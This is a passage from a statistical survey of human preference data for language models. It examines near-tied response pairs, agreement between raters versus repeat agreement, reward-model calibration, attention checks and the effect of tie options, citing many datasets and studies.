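We can also fit a distribution without assuming its shape. Tian and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into a fine grid and search for the weights on the grid points that make the distribution's moments best match the estimated ones. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, search instead for the distribution that makes the observed votes most probable. They trace the problem to the psychologist F. M. Lord, who in the 1960s wanted to estimate how ability varied across a population when each person had answered only a few test questions. In preference data, the pairs correspond to Lord's test-takers and the votes to their answers.

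Both methods are more accurate than the raw shares. With many pairs, their error shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of votes per pair, while the error of the raw shares shrinks as 1/√t. Quadrupling the votes therefore cuts their error to a quarter, compared with half for the raw shares. No method can guarantee an average error below 1/(4t), even with unlimited pairs. The moment method fails when t is large compared with the logarithm of the number of pairs, because the higher moments become too noisy to estimate. Maximum likelihood still works in that case and needs no tuning.

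Vinayak and colleagues point out that several distributions can fit the same vote counts equally well, but a program that prints a single curve shows only one of them. At 73% agreement with 15.4% of pairs splitting 2–2, one best-fitting distribution has no near-tied pairs and another has 40%. A report should give that range along with any single estimate.

A small error in p can produce a large error in the near-tied share. If every pair has p = 0.61 but is estimated at 0.59, each estimate is off by only 0.02, but the estimated near-tied share is 100% when the true share is zero. Reporting the share for a few cutoffs would show whether many pairs lie close to the boundary.

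These results suggest that a team with a fixed number of votes can estimate the near-tied share better by collecting more votes on fewer pairs. Suppose the team has 2,000 votes and the agreement rate is 73%. With two votes on each of 1,000 pairs, the near-tied share could be anywhere from zero to 56%. Four votes on each of 500 pairs might lower the upper limit to about 40%. With 25 votes on each of 80 pairs, the sampling error for a near-tied share of 14% is about eight points either way, plus some uncertainty from pairs near the boundary. This estimate is still imprecise, but only the third design comes close to measuring the share without assuming a shape for the distribution across pairs.

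### Datasets with 25 and 100 votes per pair

Few preference datasets have this many votes per pair. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) describe one, Infinity-Chat, in *Artificial Hivemind*. They built it from open-ended requests people had sent to a chatbot, such as a request for a metaphor about time. For 50 of these prompts, they collected 25 votes on each of ten pairs of responses, or 12,500 votes in all.

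Jiang and colleagues measure disagreement with *Shannon entropy*, which is zero when all 25 people give the same answer and highest when their answers are spread evenly over the options. They describe the entropies as skewed toward high values, and on some pairs the answers are spread almost evenly over all the options. Those pairs are near-tied, because an almost even spread over a symmetric scale puts nearly equal numbers of people on each side.

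A pair can have high entropy without being near-tied, however. Annotators could express a strong or weak preference or call the responses similar, and entropy treats these answers as unrelated categories. If half the annotators strongly prefer the first response and half weakly prefer it, the entropy is one bit and p is 1. If half weakly prefer the first and half weakly prefer the second, the entropy is also one bit, but p is one half. The skew therefore shows that annotators often gave different answers, but not how often they disagreed about which response was better.

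Getting a near-tied share from Infinity-Chat would require counting the votes for each response, deciding what to do with the ties, and fitting a distribution to the 500 splits. The result would apply to requests that Jiang and colleagues chose for having no single right answer.

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected even more votes per pair. They recruited 100 students from one university, and all 100 judged all 400 pairs. Each pair consisted of an AI-written answer and a real user's answer to the same question from Zhihu, Quora or Reddit, and the students chose the one they would prefer to like or endorse. The AI answers came from three methods: writing directly, writing with a real answer as an example, and revising a draft to remove excessive explanation. The researchers report the average Cohen's kappa over all couples of raters. If chance agreement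 is one half, the kappas convert as follows:

| AI answers compared with real ones | Pairs | Kappa | Agreement rate | Largest possible near-tied share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written directly | 134 | 0.672 | 84% | 34% |
| Written with an example | 134 | 0.760 | 88% | 25% |
| Revised to remove excess explanation | 132 | 0.727 | 86% | 28% |

If the researchers calculated kappa from votes labelled "AI" and "real" instead of "left" and "right", chance agreement would be slightly above one half because the AI answers won more often. The agreement rates would then be one or two percentage points higher, and the upper bounds slightly lower.

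These rates are well above the 60% to 75% that Jin and colleagues give as typical. The raters' similar backgrounds and large differences between the answers may partly explain this. If the small samples of pairs are representative, more than 60% of these students would prefer the same answer in at least two thirds of the pairs in each comparison.

The votes contain much more information than the kappas. With 100 votes, an exactly tied pair splits outside 40–60% only 3.5% of the time, so counting the pairs that split within that range would come close to the true near-tied share. Kappa averages 4,950 couples of raters per pair into one number and gives a lower bound of zero on that share.

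### Estimating p with a reward model

Most preference datasets have one vote per pair. With random response order, single votes alone cannot show how p varies between pairs. Liu and colleagues use a reward model to group similar pairs, so that votes on different pairs can substitute for repeated votes on one.

They applied this method to two datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and Skywork-Reward-Preference, each with roughly 80,000 pairs. An existing reward model first predicted the probability that a rater would prefer the first response. Such predictions are often overconfident, so the researchers *calibrated* them, adjusting them to match how often the first response won. They sorted half of each dataset by predicted probability into 30 equally sized bins of more than 1,000 pairs. In each bin, they replaced the predictions with the share of pairs in which the first response won. They then applied the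 adjusted values to the other half and plotted them.

The estimated probabilities are mostly near one half for PKU-SafeRLHF and mostly far from it for Skywork. Liu and colleagues also plot probabilities for HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, but derive them from quality scores given by people and by GPT-4. Nobody has checked those values against votes in the same way, so they are weaker evidence of how people's votes would split.

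Each calibrated probability in a plot like the one for PKU-SafeRLHF is an average of p over all the pairs in its bin. That average can be close to one half even when p isn't close to one half for any pair, so the plot doesn't establish that most pairs are near-tied. Suppose a bin contains equal numbers of pairs with p = 0.9 and p = 0.1, and the reward model can't tell them apart. The calibrated probability is 0.5 for all of them, although every pair has a clear favourite. In the extreme case, a model that has learned nothing and predicts 0.5 for every pair is perfectly calibrated, and it makes the whole dataset look near-tied.

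The size of this effect follows from the law of total variance. If m is the calibrated probability of a pair, then

E[(p − ½)²] = E[(m − ½)²] + E[Var(p | m)],

where Var(p | m) is the variance of p among pairs with the same m. The predictions are therefore closer to one half than the true probabilities are, on average, and the weaker the model, the closer they get. This is why they tend to overstate the near-tied share. It is a tendency and not a rule, because averaging can also hide ties. A bin with equal numbers of pairs at p = 0.5 and p = 0.9 has a calibrated probability of 0.7, and none of its pairs look near-tied.

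The method can also fail in the opposite direction if the reward model was trained on the votes it is predicting. The model may have memorized which response won and give it a probability near 1, even when the pair is an exact tie. Calibrating on half the dataset doesn't fix this if the model was trained on both halves. The Skywork dataset and the reward model that Liu and colleagues used for it come from the same developers, so some pairs in that dataset may look clear only because the model memorized their votes.

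Having two raters judge a small random sample of pairs would show how far the predictions can be trusted. Putting m into the formula for agreement gives the rate at which raters would agree if every p equalled its prediction. The true rate is higher by 2E[Var(p | m)]. Suppose the predictions imply 62% agreement, but the two raters agree on 73% of the sample. The variance of p among pairs with the same m then averages 0.055, so the true values typically differ from the predictions by about 0.23. With errors that large, a prediction of 0.5 is weak evidence that a pair is near-tied.

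## How does the choice of pairs change the agreement rate?

The same raters can agree more often on one dataset than on another because the second contains more near-tied pairs. Suppose raters pick the better response with probability 0.9 on clear pairs and 0.55 on near-tied ones. Two raters then agree 82% of the time on clear pairs and 50.5% of the time on near-tied pairs. If 80% of a dataset's pairs are clear, the agreement rate is 0.8 × 82% + 0.2 × 50.5% ≈ 76%. If only 40% are clear, the same raters agree 63% of the time.

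Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, compared mixes like these while keeping the raters the same. Five experts ranked reports that six AI systems had written about computer science questions, and the researchers split each ranking of three reports into pairs. Two experts agreed on 55.0% of all pairs. They agreed on 73.1% of pairs from the best and worst systems, but on only 55.3% of pairs from the best two.

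The experts could also declare ties, so these aren't forced-choice rates. There were 600 pairs in total, or about 40 for any two systems if the researchers sampled them evenly. In that case, the 18-point gap has a margin of error of about 21 points, so it could be due to chance. The researchers picked the systems using a ranking from the same experts' votes, which can exaggerate the gap.

### Which models wrote the responses

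A pair can be two samples from one model or responses from two different models. Whether raters agree less on pairs from one model depends on how much that model's responses vary.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, A is roughly ½ + d²/8 when two responses' scores differ by a small amount d. Suppose the scores of two models' responses to a prompt vary independently, each with standard deviation s, around averages that differ by g. The average of d² is then g² + 2s², so

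A ≈ ½ + (g² + 2s²)/8.

Two samples from one model have g = 0, but they can still differ in quality. If the scores are normally distributed with s = 1, the exact formula gives 64% agreement for these pairs. It gives 61% for two perfectly consistent models with g = 1 and s = 0, and about 68% for two models with g = 1 and s = 1.

If a model gives almost the same answer each time, s is small and most pairs are near-tied. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reports that two GPT-3.5 answers to the same question were very similar, and that even people occasionally couldn't tell them apart. It also reports that GPT-4, acting as a judge, agreed with human votes about 70% of the time when the two models being compared had similar win rates, and nearly 100% when one was much stronger.

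### Selecting pairs by their expected difference

Some teams keep only pairs with a large difference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests models only on pairs where the rater called one response "much better", because raters were inconsistent when they re-rated "slightly better" pairs three days later. The 95% agreement in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* partly reflects large differences between the captions, while Lv and colleagues' 71.4% is for pairs in which neither report was obviously weak. Comparing the two rates therefore doesn't show which raters were more careful.

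Screening out close pairs can raise agreement considerably, even though the raters' votes stay the same. In the dataset with 40% clear pairs, removing half of the close pairs raises agreement from 63% to 68.5%.

A developer training a reward model might instead collect votes on pairs whose winner the model can't predict, since votes it already predicts well add little information. If the model's scores were exact, these pairs would be near-tied. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) explains that the two possible votes on such a pair are almost equally likely under the Bradley–Terry model, so a reversed vote is weak evidence of an error.

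Real reward models also give predictions near 0.5 for some pairs that people find easy. In the earlier example with 73% agreement, the variance of p among pairs with the same prediction averaged 0.055. If it is also 0.055 among pairs with a prediction of 0.5, raters agree on ½ + 2 × 0.055 = 61% of those pairs. Selecting only these pairs would therefore lower the agreement rate by 12 points.

### Agreement by score margin

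Fan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ReFigBench*, provide evidence from a larger set of human votes. They asked AI agents to rebuild each of 1,000 figures from scientific papers as an editable PowerPoint slide. They tested ten combinations of four models, two *harnesses* (the software that gives a model its tools and runs its actions) and two workflows. In the direct workflow, the agent wrote code with a general-purpose slide library, and in the specialised one it used a toolchain built for PowerPoint.

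Human raters compared two anonymous slides with the original figure and chose the better one or declared a tie. This produced 4,270 blinded comparisons, of which 2,990 named a winner. Separately, GPT-5.4 scored every slide out of 100. Fan and colleagues then checked how often the slide with the higher score was also the one the rater preferred:

| Difference between the two scores | Votes naming a winner | Judge–human agreement | Agreement using the mean of three scoring runs |
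|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 points | 306 | 46.7% | 53.2% |
| 2 to under 5 | 610 | 58.2% | 60.7% |
| 5 to under 10 | 816 | 70.2% | 75.7% |
| 10 or more | 1,258 | 87.0% | 90.9% |

The vote counts are for a single scoring run. Averaging three runs moves some votes between rows.

These rates compare a judge with a rater, so they are only indirect evidence of how close the pairs are for people. Still, the last row implies that raters often agree with each other. If they prefer the judge's choice 87.0% of the time on average, two raters must agree at least 0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 77% of the time, ignoring ties. We can't tell from the first row whether raters are evenly split on those pairs or have clear favourites that the judge misses about half the time.

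Fan and colleagues favour the first explanation and treat margins below two points as ties. A slide's score typically varies by about three points between runs, so a one-point lead may well disappear on the next run. The judge's ranking of such a pair is therefore unreliable, but people might still see a clear winner. Only 154 pairs had votes from more than one rater, with 59.1% agreement, and the researchers don't break this figure down by margin.

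The judge agreed with raters 65.1% of the time when both slides came from the same model and harness, and 75.3% of the time for other pairs. Fan and colleagues attribute the gap to closer matchups, which is plausible, but some of it could also arise because the judge and the raters seem to use different criteria for a good slide. Raters ranked the specialised workflow above the direct one for four of the five combinations of model and harness. For two of those four, the judge's average scores favoured the direct workflow, because the scoring penalises slides that are harder to edit.

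### Win rates and near-tied pairs

Two models can have a 50% win rate against each other without their pairs being near-tied. If raters unanimously prefer one model on every maths question and the other on every writing task, and there are equal numbers of each, the win rate is 50% and the agreement rate is 100%.

To see how the two quantities are related, let the first response always come from the same model. Its win rate w is then the average of p over prompts, and

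A = ½ + 2(w − ½)² + 2Var(p),

where Var(p) is the variance of p between prompts. In the maths and writing example, p is always 0 or 1, so Var(p) is 0.25 and the last term adds 50 points. If p is one half on every prompt, Var(p) is zero and agreement is 50%. A 50% win rate is therefore compatible with any agreement rate from 50% to 100%. A more lopsided win rate sets a higher minimum, since A can't be below w² + (1−w)².

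The January 2026 study by Lee asks how many votes are needed to tell which of two models people prefer. The margin δ is the distance of the win rate from one half. Near an even split, the standard error of a win rate from n votes is about 1/(2√n). For a 90% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level, the margin must be about 3.24 standard errors, so

n ≈ 2.63/δ².

Halving the margin quadruples the number of votes required. Lee applied the formula to 34 matchups from Chatbot Arena, each with at least 200 votes naming a winner, and to 15 from MT-Bench, a fixed set of 80 questions:

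| Position among matchups | Chatbot Arena margin | Votes needed | MT-Bench margin | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.321 | 26 | 0.285 | 32 |
| 25th percentile | 0.190 | 73 | 0.187 | 75 |
| 10th percentile | 0.082 | 395 | 0.047 | 1,175 |

Most of these matchups are easy to decide. Six of the 34 from Chatbot Arena have margins of at most 0.10. Their median margin is 0.072, which takes about 500 votes to decide. Three of the 15 from MT-Bench are this close, and their median margin of 0.037 takes almost 1,900. All three percentiles in the table are smaller for MT-Bench than for Chatbot Arena, although Lee describes the MT-Bench margins as larger. With so few matchups, the difference could easily be noise.

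Lee recommends estimating the margin with a small pilot. In Lee's example, a 56% win rate after 50 votes implies that the comparison would require 731 votes. But the 95% interval for that win rate runs from about 42% to 70%, so the comparison could require fewer than 70 votes, or there could be no difference to find.

These margins are weak evidence of how many individual pairs are near-tied. At the median Chatbot Arena margin of 0.321, raters must agree at least 71% of the time. At a margin of 0.072, they could agree anywhere from 51% to 100% of the time. The votes can't narrow this range, because in over 99.9% of cases a prompt had only one vote for a given matchup.

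Lee also reports that preferences vary about 1.5 times as much between prompts on Chatbot Arena as on MT-Bench. This variation can't be used as Var(p) either. Chatbot Arena has one vote per prompt, so the observed win rate on each prompt is 0 or 1, and disagreement between raters can't be distinguished from a difference between prompts. MT-Bench has several votes on some questions, which averages out part of this noise and may explain some of the gap.

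Results for Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of votes on AI-generated images, come closer to measuring near-tied pairs. Lee grouped the votes by prompt as well as by the two models, and found 5,016 combinations with at least ten votes naming a winner. The vote share was between 40% and 60% in 14.2% of them. Because a combination can have as few as ten votes, this is still a rough estimate of how often p lies in that range.

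### Comparing rates from two datasets

Before using agreement rates to compare two groups of raters, we would want both datasets to have the same kinds of prompts, the same models and sampling settings, and the same rules for selecting pairs. The answer format, instructions and treatment of ties should also match. If only the mix of clear and close pairs differs, we can correct for it by calculating agreement separately for each type and averaging the results with the same weights for both datasets:

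| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of clear pairs | 80% | 40% |
| Agreement on clear pairs | 80% | 86% |
| Agreement on close pairs | 51% | 52% |
| Overall agreement | 74% | 66% |
| Agreement reweighted to half clear, half close | 65.5% | 69% |

The second dataset's raters agree more often on both types of pair, but their overall rate is eight points lower because more of their pairs were close.

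A team must sort pairs into clear and close without using the votes it is comparing. If it called a pair clear whenever its two raters agreed, agreement on clear pairs would be 100% by definition. The team could instead use a separate set of ratings or a judge's score margin, after checking that human agreement rises with that margin. The judge's scores in *STATe-of-Thoughts* would fail that check.

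Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise if one type of pair is rare. Only 40 of the 200 doubly rated pairs in the first dataset are close, and giving them half the total weight raises the standard error from 3.1 to 4.3 points. Reweighting is impossible if a dataset contains no close pairs.

The weight given to each type of pair can decide which group of raters looks better. Brocai and Becker had AI judges compare pairs of school texts twice, in opposite orders, and measured how often each judge picked the same text both times. They sorted the pairs by the gap between readability scores derived from teachers' judgements. On the closest quarter of pairs, GPT-5.4-nano was consistent 72% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 66%. On the farthest quarter, nano was consistent 90% of the time and mini 96%. An equal mix of these two quarters gives both judges 81%, but nano scores higher if the mix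 has more close pairs, and mini does if it has more distant ones. The ranking of two groups of human raters could depend on the mix in the same way, so a report should give the agreement rate for each type of pair alongside any reweighted total.

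## Does an even split mean indifference or a difference in taste?

A pair with p = 0.5 may be *indifferent*, meaning that every rater finds the responses equally good and guesses, or *divided*, meaning that half the raters always prefer one response and half always prefer the other. Two raters agree 50% of the time in both cases, so collecting votes from more people can't tell these pairs apart. *Repeat agreement*, the rate at which a rater gives the same answer when shown the same pair again, can. It is 50% on the indifferent pair, because raters guess again, and 100% on the divided pair.

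A developer can train a model to give either response when raters are indifferent between the two. But if raters are evenly divided because their tastes differ, half of all users will get the response they like less whichever one the model learns to give, so it would help to know who prefers what.

Halpern and colleagues assume that every annotator has a fixed preference between any two responses, so they treat every even split as a difference in taste. They also point out that votes without annotators' identities aren't enough to work out the underlying preferences, because infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences produce the same values of p.

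### Repeat agreement and differences between raters

Let pᵢ be the chance that rater i picks the first response on a given occasion. The preference probability p is the average of pᵢ over the pool. If rater i votes twice, independently, the two votes match with probability pᵢ² + (1−pᵢ)². The average of a squared quantity is the square of its average plus its variance, so averaging over raters gives

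R = p² + (1−p)² + 2Var(pᵢ) = A + 2Var(pᵢ),

where R is repeat agreement and Var(pᵢ) is the variance across raters. Repeat agreement therefore exceeds the agreement rate by twice this variance. For a whole dataset, the variance is averaged over pairs.

On an evenly split pair, A is always 50%, and R depends on how firm the individual preferences are:

| Raters on an evenly split pair | Var(pᵢ) | Agreement rate | Repeat agreement |
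|---|---|---|---|
| All guess | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Half have pᵢ = 0.7, half have 0.3 | 0.04 | 50% | 58% |
| Half have pᵢ = 0.8, half have 0.2 | 0.09 | 50% | 68% |
| Half have pᵢ = 0.9, half have 0.1 | 0.16 | 50% | 82% |
| Half always pick each response | 0.25 | 50% | 100% |

A repeat agreement rate of 68% is also ambiguous. It could mean that every rater leans mildly one way or the other, or that 36% of raters have firm preferences, split evenly between the two options, and the other 64% guess. Telling these cases apart would take more than two votes from each rater.

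The formula also splits disagreement into two parts:

1 − A = (1 − R) + 2Var(pᵢ).

Suppose two different raters agree 70% of the time, and a rater who judges the same pairs twice gives the same answer 80% of the time. Of the 30 percentage points of disagreement between different raters, 20 would remain if each rater were compared only with themselves, and the other 10 come from stable differences between people. The average variance between raters in the probability of choosing a given response is half of that 10-point difference, or 0.05.

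R can't be lower than A as long as each rater's pᵢ stays the same between sessions, because a variance can't be negative. But if every rater switched from one response to the other, perhaps after a news event, A would be 100% in both sessions and R would be zero.

Having ten raters vote twice on a single pair is enough to recognise an extreme case, because ten raters who were guessing would all repeat their answers only about once in a thousand times. Estimating the average gap for a dataset, R − A, to within about four percentage points takes roughly 1,000 repeated votes and 1,000 comparisons between different raters.

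### Memory of the first answer

Raters who remember their first answer may give it again, which inflates repeat agreement. If this happens on a fraction m of the pairs, the measured rate is m + (1−m)R. With m = 40%, a pair on which raters are indifferent has a measured repeat agreement of 70%. Someone who did not correct for this would infer a variance of 0.1 between raters who have no preference.

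A longer interval between sessions reduces this problem, but few studies use one. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported repeat agreement. Fifteen of these gave too little information to work out the interval, and most of the others repeated items within the same session. Two studies compared different intervals, one from a few minutes to a few days and the other from a week to a month, and both found that raters became less consistent as the interval grew. Either fading memory or changing opinions would produce this pattern.

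Even an expert's interpretation can change a lot over time. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment with one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "disruption". The expert, who had designed the labels, repeated the task after gaps of five weeks to ten months. Cohen's kappa between the expert's attempts was 0.47 to 0.73 for the segment boundaries, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels. Carelessness alone is unlikely to explain the low agreement on labels, because it should have disturbed the boundaries as well. This is one person doing a task very different from comparing responses, but it shows that repeat agreement after several months can be low for reasons other than indifference.

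### Repeat agreement in practice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, from October 2026, measures how often people make the same choice when they compare the same two AI responses again. Participants compared two answers to a question they had asked ChatGPT. The model had access to personal information about the participant for one answer but not the other. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of these comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices.

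The ten raters preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of the comparisons. The rate was 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had first called a response "slightly better" and 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had called it "much better". If we treat the comparisons as independent, the 95% interval for the overall rate is about 57% to 79%. The interval for the 15-point gap between slight and strong preferences is about −7 to 37 points, so the gap could be due to chance. The uncertainty is larger than these intervals suggest because the comparisons came from only ten people.

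Participants could also answer "about the same", and a switch from a preference to a tie presumably counted as a failure to repeat, which would make the repeat rate lower than in a forced choice. But the researchers had used a language model to select pairs with substantial differences, so nearly identical responses don't easily explain the inconsistency.

Each participant judged answers to their own questions and nobody else voted on the same pairs, so the study has no rate of agreement between people to compare with the 68.0%. If all ten people were equally consistent, 68% would mean that each gave one answer 80% of the time. We can't tell whether other people would lean the same way.

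The repeat rate in *PARIKSHA* is much higher, at over 90%. Its pairs may have been clearer, or its raters may have remembered more of them.

Abercrombie and colleagues measured both kinds of agreement on the same items, although their raters labelled texts instead of comparing responses. Sixteen crowdworkers labelled 50 items for each of four tasks and did so again two weeks later. The last column of the table shows how much of the disagreement between raters would remain if each were compared only with themselves, which is (1 − R)/(1 − A):

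| Task | Agreement rate | Repeat agreement | Disagreement that remains within raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% | 81% |
| Is its sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% | 85% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% | 66% |
| Does a word refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% | 82% |
| All tasks | 66.7% | 74.2% | 77% |

More than three quarters of the disagreement would therefore exist even without stable differences between people. This share may be unusually high because the researchers chose items that had caused disagreement in the original datasets. Still, it suggests that not every split vote reflects a difference in taste.

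The gap between the two rates is largest for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, which many people would expect to be the most objective. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) provides similar evidence. Its annotators could choose several labels for each question of this kind, but chose only one in 83% of their responses. The paper concludes that much of the variation comes from differences between people and not from uncertainty within each person. However, someone who chooses a single label may not choose it again. Abercrombie and colleagues' raters changed their answers to such questions 27% of the time.

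Abercrombie and colleagues suggest that low agreement between raters combined with high repeat agreement indicates a subjective item, and that low rates of both indicate an ambiguous or difficult item, or poor annotation. Their own test didn't support this. Two researchers classified items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and these classes had no significant relationship with the two rates. The test was weak, though, because the researchers often disagreed about the classes, with a kappa between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task. The relation R = A + 2Var(pᵢ) doesn't depend on the test's outcome, but it doesn't explain why raters differ.

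### Torn raters and different readings of the question

A rater can have low repeat agreement without being indifferent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* examines PRISM, a dataset in which people scored AI responses, and finds cases where someone scored an identical exchange more than once. One person gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" scores of 87 and 54.

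According to the paper, a routine greeting gives people little basis for a preference, so they produce a number because the task requires one. The neutral answer is different because it can seem balanced or evasive, and its score depends on which impression comes to mind. A rater choosing between that answer and a more opinionated one might care about both considerations but weigh them differently each time. If someone prefers one response 75% of the time, the paper accepts that as a weak preference and a defensible basis for training.

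The researchers classified 44 such cases, attributing 25 to people having no real preference and 14 to people constructing a preference on the spot. They selected only cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, so these counts don't measure how often people change their answers.

High repeat agreement can be misleading too. Suppose half the raters think "helpful" means informative and the other half think it means emotionally supportive. They might split evenly on a pair and repeat their answers every time, even if they all agree on which response is more informative and which is more supportive. Clearer instructions could remove the split. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria, because consistency checks can't detect this problem.

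### Evidence about the causes of disagreement

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, from October 2025, argues that shared indifference differs from legitimate disagreement. Raters who all say that two responses are equally good agree with each other, but a forced choice makes them appear to disagree. In one of the paper's examples of legitimate disagreement, two annotators preferred different answers to the question of whether a language model would need a body to be sentient. One answer says no, and the other calls it an open question. The example is plausible, but a single vote from each person can't show that either would vote the same way again.

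The paper takes its figures on disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, who looked for causes by reading the pairs. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, leaving out pairs on which every answer was a tie or a slight preference. This gave 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then classified samples of these pairs by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. The most frequent were:

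| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |
| Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

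The researchers conclude that most of the disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than simple noise. This is good evidence that the responses differed in ways people could disagree about, but weaker evidence that raters had firm, opposing tastes. Nobody voted on the same pair twice, and a difference in length can split raters with firm tastes or leave a single rater torn between detail and brevity. Requiring at least one strong preference also removed many of the pairs on which raters were probably indifferent, so the percentages don't apply to all split votes.

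On 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. This is more direct evidence of divided pairs, because someone who is guessing has little reason to report a strong preference.

Datasets that record who cast each vote allow another test, even without repeats. Take two different pairs, each with a long and a short response, on which the pool splits evenly. If rater i picks the longer response with probability pᵢ on one pair and qᵢ on the other, the rater makes the same choice on both pairs with probability

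½ + 2Cov(pᵢ, qᵢ),

where Cov is the covariance across raters. Raters who guess make the same choice half the time. If half the pool picks the longer response 80% of the time and the other half picks it 20% of the time, the rate is 68%, just as it would be if they had seen the same pair twice. Remembering the first answer matters much less here because the pairs are different. A rate near 50% wouldn't rule out stable tastes, though, since raters might care about something other than length.

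### Random votes

Careless raters also lower the agreement rate, as in the coin-flipping model by Liu and colleagues. If a fraction e of all votes in a dataset is random, A − ½ shrinks by a factor of (1−e)². With e = 10%, an agreement rate of 80% falls to

½ + 0.9² × 0.3 ≈ 74%.

Repeat agreement shrinks in the same way if every rater votes at random equally often. A low repeat rate on an evenly split pair could therefore reflect carelessness or indifference. Pairs with an obvious winner help to separate them, since careful raters have no reason to change their answers there. Teams can repeat some of these pairs and use others as *attention checks*, which test whether a rater picks the obviously better response:

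| Raters and evenly split pair | Attention checks passed | Repeat agreement on obvious pairs | Repeat agreement on the split pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful raters, indifferent pair | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Careful raters, divided pair | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% random votes, indifferent pair | 95% | 90.5% | 50% |
| 10% random votes, divided pair | 95% | 90.5% | 90.5% |

A random vote passes an attention check half the time, so the fraction of random votes, e, is twice the failure rate. If raters fail 5% of the checks, e is 10%, and a team can correct the agreement rate, A, by dividing A − ½ by 0.9² and adding ½ back. This turns 74.3% back into 80%. If raters pass every check, the team should look to near-tied pairs or differences in taste to explain a rate of 74%. The correction assumes that raters are as careful on ordinary pairs as on the checks, which may not hold if they recognise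 the checks or get tired of reading long responses.

Pairs used as attention checks need a right answer. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) includes repeated pairs and pairs of identical responses in a study where people rate how similar two responses are. Identical pairs work as checks there because an attentive rater should call them highly similar. They wouldn't work in a forced choice about quality, because even a careful rater would have to guess.

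Repeat agreement also depends on whether every rater guesses occasionally or a few guess all the time. Suppose careful raters always agree. If 10% of each rater's votes are random, both the agreement rate and repeat agreement are 90.5%. If instead 10% of raters always guess and the rest never do, the agreement rate is still 90.5%, but repeat agreement is 95%. This gap comes entirely from the careless raters, but it looks like a difference in taste. Twenty checks per person will almost certainly expose someone who always guesses, but someone who guesses a tenth of the time has about a 36% chance of passing all twenty.

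A few bad raters don't seem to explain the inconsistency that Abercrombie and colleagues found. Individual raters repeated their earlier answers between 67.5% and 81.5% of the time. The standard deviation was 4.3 points, and with 200 items per person, chance alone would produce one of about three. All the raters might have been somewhat inattentive, as the researchers acknowledge. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. Written reasons for each vote may help, but *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* notes that they don't reliably separate careless votes from legitimate disagreement.

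Removing inconsistent raters can also change the result. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people scored how harmful prompts were, the more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Consistency and high scores may be linked partly because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. For preference votes, a team can avoid some of this distortion by judging raters only on pairs with an obvious winner, because counting changed answers on near-tied pairs would penalise careful raters for having no preference.

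## How does a tie option change agreement?

Adding a tie option usually lowers agreement on near-tied pairs. In a forced choice, raters who have no preference must guess. A tie option lets them all give the same answer, but only some of them vote for a tie, while others still pick a response.

### Exact agreement with three answers

Suppose a randomly drawn rater picks the first response with probability a, the second with probability b and the tie option with probability t, the pair's tie share. *Exact agreement* requires both raters to choose the same one of these three answers. If they vote independently, its probability is

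a² + b² + t².

On an evenly split pair, the raters who name a winner divide equally, so a and b are both (1−t)/2, and exact agreement is

(1−t)²/2 + t².

| Tie share t | Exact agreement on an evenly split pair |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10% | 41.5% |
| 20% | 36% |
| One third | 33% |
| 50% | 37.5% |
| Two thirds | 50% |
| 80% | 66% |
| 100% | 100% |

When few raters vote for a tie, each additional percentage point of tie votes lowers agreement by almost a point. If 10% of raters vote for a tie and the rest split evenly between the two responses, a rater who votes for a tie matches another rater only 10% of the time, while one who guesses a winner matches 45% of the time. Exact agreement is lowest when all three answers are equally common. It is higher than in a forced choice only if more than two thirds of raters vote for a tie.

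Tie votes lower agreement even more on clear pairs. If a share t of votes are ties and raters who name a winner agree at rate A, exact agreement is (1−t)²A + t². Suppose 90% of the raters who name a winner prefer the same response, so that A is 82%. A tie share of 10% then lowers exact agreement to 67%, and the tie share would have to reach 90% for exact agreement to return to 82%.

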